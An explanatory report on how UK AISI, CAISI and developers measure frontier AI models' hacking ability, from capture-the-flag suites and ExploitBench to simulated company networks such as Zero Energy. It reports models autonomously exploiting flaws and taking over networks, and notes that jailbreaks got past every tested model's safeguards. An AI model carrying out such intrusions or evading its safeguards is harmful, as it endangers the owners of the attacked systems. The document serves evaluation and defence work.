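# How governments and companies test the hacking ability of advanced AI models, and how defenders get the same tools

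## What is being tested, and why attack and defence are hard to separate

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can read and write computer code well enough to find security flaws in it. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have been measuring whether a model can break into a computer system, how much of the work it can do without a person, and how often it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began its tests in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 account of the first two years. Its US counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in 2024 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Large developers also test their own models. Attack and defence are hard to separate in all of this work because breaking into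 a system takes largely the same skill as finding what needs repair in it.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, such as read another person's files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding a flaw does not by itself produce an exploit, and testers often score the two separately. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw, and it protects only the computers that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it.

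A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) used a simple scaffold to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each step, the scaffold sent the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that had happened so far. The model replied with a command. The scaffold ran the command on a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and repeated the process until the model solved the task or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the US tests. Testers now often set the limit as a token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, measured in short pieces called tokens.

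A score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold and budget. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one model and raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. An attacker who builds a better scaffold than the testers did will get better results from the model than its score suggests.

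Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a released model from helping with attacks. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for accounts that misuse it. Filters and monitoring depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its files, users can switch off both. UK AISI found that basic techniques also cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. In July 2026 UK AISI singled out hacking as a field where this loss of safeguards matters especially.

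### One flaw, two uses

Suppose a model reads the code of a program that runs on millions of computers and finds a flaw nobody knew about. The model, the request and the answer could be identical whether the user plans to attack or defend. The program's maintainers would use the finding to write a patch for users to install, while a criminal group would use it to write an exploit and could try it on anyone who runs the program. If both have the finding, the outcome depends on who acts first. Publishing a patch does not end the risk, because it also alerts attackers to the flaw while many computers still lack the fix.

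Google used an AI agent, Big Sleep, for defence, to find a critical flaw in a widely deployed database engine. Bengio and colleagues cite this as one example of models' particular strength at discovering vulnerabilities.

Hacking ability is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves harmful and protective purposes. Testers cannot tell from the model alone which purpose gains more. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that the balance fluctuates and depends partly on factors outside the models. Bengio and colleagues point to choices about who gets access, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment. They also say attackers have an advantage because they can use AI tools without any assurance of quality, while defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and have no standard method for assuring their quality. For example, a tool that crashes the target one time in ten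 may be good enough for a thief but not for a hospital.

Dual use also limits what safeguards can achieve. Someone who asks a model to check code for flaws may have written the code or stolen it, and the request can be identical in both cases. A model that refuses all such requests also turns away the people who maintain the code, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could weaken national security by slowing the spread of defensive tools. The problem is milder in some other fields. UK AISI observed that safeguards may be easier to build without blocking useful work when a category of misuse has few benign applications, and it found models much better defended against biological misuse than against most other kinds. Hacking has many benign applications, which is a reason to consider who is asking as well as what they ask.

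### Capability, uplift and safeguards

Tests in this field measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do alone. It is usually a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise that ends when the model recovers a hidden piece of text called the flag. Because the flag is a fixed string, a computer can mark the answer, and testers can run hundreds of attempts at low cost.

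An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing participants who have the model with others who have only, for example, an internet connection. UK AISI's clearest published figure comes from biology, where non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The government hacking tests of 2024 included no comparable study. UK AISI did try something close to the reverse, by measuring how much help the model needed from a person to succeed. US AISI and UK AISI report that in one task with three vulnerabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently found two but could not complete the core of the task, even with hints. In an easier task, it failed to produce a working exploit even after testers gave it the right strategy and partly written code.

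A model's capability, meaning what it can do alone, can differ from its uplift, meaning how much it helps a person. Even if a model never finishes an attack alone, it may still save a beginner months of study. Models that can finish one raise a separate worry, because human labour no longer limits how many attacks can run at once.

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Testers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets past the safeguards. By December 2025, UK AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, so the effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether one can be found. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas.

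A capability score does not describe what an ordinary user will get from the released product. The version of OpenAI's o1 that the US and UK governments tested in 2024 lacked some of the protections planned for the public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This is a sensible way to test for danger, because the underlying ability remains if safeguards fail.

### Why a score is not a forecast

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, start from ordinary risk analysis, in which an analyst identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A capability test identifies a hazard and partly estimates how often it will occur. It doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt the model, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, lets them work without expertise or helps them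 avoid detection. It also doesn't measure how much damage they would do, which depends on who they are and whether the model lets them do anything new.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. Language models write such messages well, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, counted a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck, though they acknowledge that adoption may simply have been slow, in which case the increase would come later. The example also involves a model that takes over only one small step of a crime. It is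 weaker evidence about a model that can perform most of the steps, because such a model removes several bottlenecks at once.

Attempts to put numbers on the missing factors show how much they matter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses scores on two public sets of hacking tasks to estimate quantities such as the number of ransomware attackers and the damage per attack, although it acknowledges that ransom size probably has little to do with either score. In one set of estimates, with language models standing in for human experts, the high figure for total risk is about 200 times the low one at the capabilities of the time. Raising capabilities until models can complete both task sets almost doubles the middle figure. Simulated experts are weak evidence for any particular amount of damage, but the comparison illustrates how little of the uncertainty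 better tests would remove.

Scores can also overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. The answers may have been in the model's training data. Most tests cover isolated skills, and a model that does well with a program's source code may do much worse without it, and real intruders often don't have it. Bengio and colleagues cite a system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 contest at high-school level and solved nothing in a professional one. They also report that outsiders with better scaffolds have drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. The scores are still useful. UK AISI wrote in May 2026 that evaluations are an imperfect measure of real-world impact, but that the pace of change pointed to a growing potential for tangible risks.

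### The government tests of 2024

The first published results were modest. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024, covered five models already in public use. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, gave them 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that its own experts had written and kept private. A model passed a puzzle if it succeeded at least once in three attempts. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles. On the university puzzles, they sometimes worked out what a compiled file did but made no progress on any other type of problem. Scores on the private puzzles were similar, so memorised answers probably did not explain the results. The models' safeguards were also weak. Using simple attacks, UK AISI got every model it tried to comply with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.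 The institute added that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

In November 2024 US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint results, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. UK AISI used 47 tasks, which experts had graded by the skill a person would need to solve them. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the tasks at the level of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer without security training, and 36% of those at apprentice level, meaning one to three years of professional experience. Every model in the comparison failed three tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above. US AISI used 40 public tasks from professional-level competitions, and the model solved 32.5% of them.

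A month later, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 scored 45% on the 40 public tasks, against 35% for the best of the other models tested. The three tasks that only o1 solved all involved cryptography. At apprentice level, o1 scored 36%, against 46% for the best other model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 36% at the same level in November. (The summary in US AISI and UK AISI's technical report also gives o1 46%, but its results section agrees with the lower figure.) There were only 14 apprentice tasks in November and 13 in December, so a single task moved the score by seven or eight points, and a ten-point gap is weak evidence of which model was stronger.

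For each of the 40 public tasks, the institutes knew how long the fastest human team in the original competition had taken. That time was more than 75 minutes for 16 of the tasks, and neither o1 nor any of the four models tested alongside it solved any of those 16.

Later models have surpassed all of these results. UK AISI reports that the success rate on apprentice tasks rose from below 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later, and in 2025 it tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes further improvement. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks.

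The consequences of testing have changed as well. In 2024 the institutes gave their findings to developers before release and published them some weeks afterwards, warning readers not to take them as a sign that a model was fit for release. Since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, hacking ability has been one factor in deciding who may use the strongest models. Testers score a model on a set of tasks, and the developer or a government compares the score with a threshold to decide whether and how to release the model. If the model is not released to the public, someone must choose which defenders get it and on what terms.

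## Short hacking tasks and the scores built on them

In November 2024, UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 47 hacking tasks. By April 2026, the institute's suite had 95 tasks, all capture-the-flag. The institute calls these tasks narrow because each one tests one skill in isolation. It also uses them to estimate how fast hacking ability is growing, so the suite's limits affect that estimate as well as the scores of individual models.

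### Ninety-five tasks in four tiers

UK AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. The two easier tiers are for technical non-experts and apprentices. Practitioner tasks require roughly three to ten years of work in cybersecurity, and expert tasks require more than ten. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 tasks from a suite that had grown to 96, so that new models could be compared with old ones. Only eight of the 70 were expert tasks, compared with 25 apprentice tasks.

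Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the harder tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. These include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploiting several kinds of memory flaw, attacking cryptography, and analysing disguised malware.

A model tries each task several times, and its score for a tier is the average share of attempts that succeed. UK AISI has given recent models five attempts per task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens in the two easier tiers and up to 50 million in the two harder ones. Averaging attempts is stricter than the institute's 2024 rule, which counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task would have passed under the 2024 rule about 97% of the time, but it scores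 only 30% on that task under the newer method. Scores from 2024 and 2026 therefore can't be compared directly, even within the same tier.

By early 2026, only the expert tier could still distinguish between the leading models. Every current frontier model had solved all the basic tasks since at least February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tasks.

### Why the top two cannot be ranked

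UK AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 at the end of April 2026. On the expert tasks, The Decoder reports average success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI's margins on the top two scores were plus or minus 8.0 and 8.7 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 79%, and Mythos Preview's from about 60% to 77%. Each model's score lies well inside the other's range, so the 2.8-point gap is almost no evidence of which is better.

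The tier may have only 21 tasks. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which is what 21 tasks with five attempts each would produce. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview. To compare the models more reliably, the institute would need more expert tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would probably add little, since a model that can solve a task once tends to solve it again.

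Mythos Preview's score has changed by more than the gap between the two models. Earlier in April, UK AISI had measured it at 73% on expert tasks. Both models lead GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by at least 16 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

### From success rates to a length of time

Once models solve nearly all the tasks in a tier, their success rate on that tier is no longer useful for tracking progress. UK AISI therefore also calculates a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method.

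The calculation starts with how long a security expert would need to complete each task in the suite. The institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low.

Models then attempt the tasks with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The same limit applies to the hard tasks that get up to 50 million tokens when the institute scores the tiers. The institute measures a task's length by how long it takes an expert, and uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, assuming tasks like those in the suite and the same 2.5 million token limit.

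The 16 minutes is how long an expert would take, and the model may take more or less time. Tasks of that length also vary in difficulty for a model, because models struggle with some things that people do quickly and find some slow human work easy. The same model would have a longer horizon at 50% reliability than at 80%. Even at 80%, an attack that needs five steps in a row, each with an independent 80% chance of success, would succeed only about a third of the time.

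To measure the pace of progress, UK AISI takes the horizons of the models that were the most capable at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to them. On such a curve the horizon always takes the same time to double. If the horizon starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*h* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

In November 2025 the institute estimated that *d* was 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Over 14.1 months, a horizon of 16 minutes grows to about 54 minutes if it doubles every 8 months, but to 128 minutes, after three doublings, if it doubles every 4.7 months. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours, a full working day, would take a little over three years at the slower rate and a little under two at the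 faster one.

UK AISI fitted the curve to only a small number of models and does not offer it as a forecast. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so the trend does not depend on a single model.

Other estimates are similar. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering, and UK AISI calculates from METR's results that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. Lyptus also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of about three hours,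 but at 50% reliability, so that figure isn't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

I would not treat this agreement as three independent confirmations.

All three groups compare models with human completion times on self-contained tasks, so if such tasks make models look more capable than they are, all three estimates share that error. The estimates support a doubling time measured in months more strongly than they support 4.7 months over 6.

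### Where the time horizon ran out

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the 8-month and 4.7-month trends predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its tasks were too short to show how good the models were.

Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once the institute lifted the limit. To find the length at which a model's success falls to 80%, testers need tasks long enough that it sometimes fails. If it succeeds at every length, the data give a lower bound for the horizon but no upper bound, so UK AISI's error bars for the two models extend far upwards. The human times are also least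 reliable for the six longest tasks, because the institute timed only a few experts on them.

The token limit kept the measure usable for a while, because without it models succeeded so often that UK AISI could not calculate a horizon. But 2.5 million tokens is a low limit, one-fortieth of what the institute allows in its simulated network attacks, and a well-funded attacker would have no reason to stay within it. A fixed limit also favors models that use fewer tokens, so some of the growth in the horizon may come from more efficient token use rather than the ability to solve harder problems. A later UK AISI study found that raising the limit changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

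UK AISI said in May that it was developing harder tests. It had published no further post on the time horizon by late November 2026.

### ExploitBench and its milestones

A test can stay useful for longer if it gives credit for partial progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does this for one piece of software, V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target. It runs on billions of devices, and Google has added many layers of protection to it and offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the flaws in the test.

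The benchmark has 41 of these flaws, all reported in 2024 or later. For each one, the model gets the flawed version of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It must then turn the known flaw into an exploit, as an attacker might after a patch comes out.

Lee and Brumley divide the route to a full exploit into 16 milestones, grouped in five tiers. The model first has to reach the flawed code, then make the flaw produce a visible effect, such as a crash. In the third tier, it gains some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, an internal barrier meant to contain the damage from such flaws. In the fourth, it gains control beyond the sandbox. In the fifth, it takes over the program and runs code of its choosing.

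A program does the marking, without using an AI judge or relying on the model's own report of success. For the lower milestones, it checks which code ran and compares the flawed version of V8 with the repaired one. For the higher milestones, it sets a challenge with new random values each time, and the model's exploit must meet it in all three rounds to get credit.

Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on spending or time would penalise models with expensive or slow providers. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one attempt.

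| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test would have given every model here except Mythos Preview a zero. The milestones show that Haiku 4.5 rarely got past reaching the code, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 gained some control through many flaws but then stopped at the sandbox. Lee and Brumley found that attempts stalled with widely varying amounts of the budget left, so running out of turns was generally not the cause.

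Scaffolds made some difference. GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it worked through OpenAI's command-line tool. With prompts that coached the models partway through, GPT-5.5 gained some control on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its attempts ended early with technical failures. Neither change nearly closed the gap with Mythos Preview, which was also the most expensive model to run, at an average of $204 per attempt against $51 for GPT-5.5.

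The gap is striking because the two models nearly tied on UK AISI's expert tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the confusion about the two models to tests on which both were already close to the maximum score. That explanation fits the easier tiers of UK AISI's suite better than the expert tier, where both models still failed about three attempts in ten. The expert tier also tests several skills, and Mythos Preview's advantage may be mostly in writing exploits.

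### What an ExploitBench percentage means

Published ExploitBench scores are often a single percentage, which is easy to misread. CAISI, for example, reports the share of all available milestones that a model reached. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5, with margins of 1.1 points. GPT-5.5's score does not mean that it exploited two-fifths of the flaws, because two of the 16 milestones require only that a model reach the flawed code, which it can largely do by reading the patch. A model that did only this for every flaw would score 12.5%.

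The gap between two models can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Mythos Preview's percentage is 1.4 times GPT-5.5's, but in Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview used 18 flaws to run its own code and GPT-5.5 used none. The percentage is more useful for tracking models' progress, because it can change even when no model finishes an exploit, but the number of finished exploits matters more to someone worried about attacks.

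### CAISI's combined scale

CAISI also combines results from several tests into one number per model. It borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which examiners use to work out how able students are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. In CAISI's version, every model has an ability *A* and every task a difficulty *D*. On the scale of CAISI's charts, the chance that the model solves the task is

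1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*)/400)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The hacking scale uses ExploitBench, two older public benchmarks and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges that CAISI assembled from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

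A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success on the same task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 1, which is a chance of about 91%. If the weaker model has a 1% chance, the stronger one has about 9%, and if the weaker one has 90%, the stronger one has about 99%. The same lead can therefore produce a large or small difference in success rates, depending on how hard the test is.

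The main advantage of the scale is that it can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. A model with few results gets a wider margin of error, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had only its ExploitBench results. The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model's hacking ability, which implies that a model with a higher number has a better chance on every task. CAISI's results raise some doubt about this. Mythos Preview is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but on CTF-Archive GPT-5.5 scores 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. The margins of error on CTF-Archive are nearly three points each, so the reversal could be chance, but a general lead as large as the one on ExploitBench should have appeared there too. CAISI chose the single-number method because it is simple and predicts results well, which can be true on average even if the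 method misjudges particular skills.

The scale also has the problem that ended UK AISI's time horizon. If a model solves every task, any sufficiently high ability fits its results about equally well, and only harder tasks can narrow the range.

### The scores of autumn 2026

ExploitBench lasted less than four months as a test of the strongest models. Lee and Brumley's paper is dated 15 May 2026, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which accompanied the model's release, gives 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model in this field, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and on almost all of Anthropic's other hacking tests. OpenAI doesn't say exactly how it calculated its percentages,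 so they may not be comparable with CAISI's.

Some of the flaws had been public for more than two years by then, so a perfect score could partly reflect memorized training data. OpenAI had the same concern and built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and Sol scored 5.5%.

Memory is only one possible reason for the fall from 100% to 39.0%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and Google may have strengthened V8 in the meantime. Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% is even harder to interpret, because the two figures may measure different things. OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of how often a model ran its own code, while the older score may have given credit for earlier milestones. These uncertainties don't affect Astra's lead over Sol on the newer set, because both models faced the same flaws. Astra also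 found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, so memory alone can't explain its result.

On other tests, models could still improve their scores. ExploitGym, a collection of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system, gives credit only for finished exploits. Astra scored 42.4% on it and Sol 30.3%. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, so the test may soon be too easy to distinguish newer models.

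Some practitioners had given up on public tests well before this. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that his company had judged them "totally saturated" by the end of 2025 (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells AI-driven security testing and had given its agents extra training and human expertise, so its experience doesn't show that ordinary models had reached the same point. Every publicly available model at first failed ExploitBench, which came out months later. Slater's other complaint, that the tests cover only the basics, has held up better. He argued that new tests should measure whether a model can carry out a long attack in a realistic environment, and at what cost. UK AISI has moved in that direction. Its newest published hacking results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come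 from a simulated company network.

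## Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where a whole attack can take place safely. Testers give a model a goal, such as taking control of the network, and leave it to work out how. UK AISI has published results for three ranges: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Models completed all three between April and December 2026.

### What a range adds to short tasks

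UK AISI notes that a real attack, unlike a capture-the-flag task, involves dozens of linked steps across many computers and several parts of a network, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. A model tested on a simulated network therefore has to plan, use what it learned on one computer when it reaches the next, and notice when an approach isn't working.

A model's ability to recover from mistakes matters a great deal over so many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one. If a single failure ended the attack, the model would finish about 3% of the time. If it could notice each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, it would complete each step 99% of the time and the whole attack about 72% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but two models with similar scores on short tasks could still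 perform very differently on a range.

Ranges provide fewer results than short tasks. In May 2026, UK AISI had only two ranges, compared with 95 short tasks, and it left the ranges out of its time horizon estimates for that reason. It usually gave recent models ten attempts at a range, so one lucky or unlucky attempt changes the completion rate by ten percentage points.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

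The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute planted a vulnerable route through the network for models to find. It counts how many steps a model completes, so an unfinished attack earns partial credit. Recent models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

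Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. If each finished attempt counts as 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18, so most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it finished.

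GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI put it at 3 of 10 in May without explaining the change. The difference hardly affects the comparison with Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that both models averaged around 22 steps after using 100 million tokens. Both were still improving at that limit, and UK AISI expected further gains with more tokens.

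In May UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. By itself, that is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least three completions in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office IT, so UK AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily mean it was weak at attacking industrial systems.

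Because a model's hacking ability can change between checkpoints, a government that tests one version before release may have an outdated result a few weeks later, even if the developer has not announced a new model.

Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. Testers told the models to attack and gave them access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to get. The ranges had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked many common defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. UK AISI planned to test this on harder ranges.

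### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is the first of the harder ranges with published results. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for corporate systems, network management, and research and development. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no deliberately planted way to break in. Its builders modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review.

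The institute built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, helped review its security architecture. The project took five months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Zero Energy's protections included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on individual machines to detect and block attacks.

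The testers knew that The Last Ones had a way through, so they could attribute a failure to the model. Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model might have failed because there was nothing to find. If a model succeeded, it had found a way through that the builders had not intended to leave.

UK AISI tested three OpenAI models by telling them to gain administrative control of the research section, without further guidance. Zorz reports the median times and costs in the table.

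| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) took its headline from that run, but the model's median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months people spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need, because building a test is a different task from passing it.

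GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate, at a few hundred dollars per run, would be high enough to worry a company with a similar network, since an attacker can try again.

An attacker can also run several attempts at once. Constantin reports that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours, and none was shorter than 5 hours and 18 minutes. They would have taken more than four days one after another, so some of them must have overlapped.

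The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is the most informative part of the result, although UK AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Shorter tests had shown a much smaller gap. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol averaged 94% success on individual network attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, so those challenges were nearly too easy for both.

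UK AISI also saw the Astra models work in a way it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Thesis9, the institute called this "original and experimental security research". An attacker capable of such research can discover new weaknesses, so a defender who has closed every known one is still exposed. The NCSC responded with a post addressed to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

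### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results do not apply to the publicly available product.

The range also had no security team, human or AI, to watch for signs of an attack and respond, though its automated protection was running. In a real company, a team would have had around 15 hours to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and shut the model out, but the test could not show whether the team would have noticed. The test also could not show whether the model could keep its access or do serious damage on a live network, because a run ended in success once the model had administrative control.

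A network configuration error made the models' task easier. UK AISI had meant them to start outside the company's protected systems, but the error let them reach internal services from the beginning, though without login details. Because they started like an intruder who had already got inside, the result is strong evidence about moving through a hardened network but weak evidence about breaking into one. If all three models had the same head start, the error does not explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

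Other differences from a real network are harder to weigh. Zorz lists several:

- The testers had switched off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security.
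- It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a large organisation.

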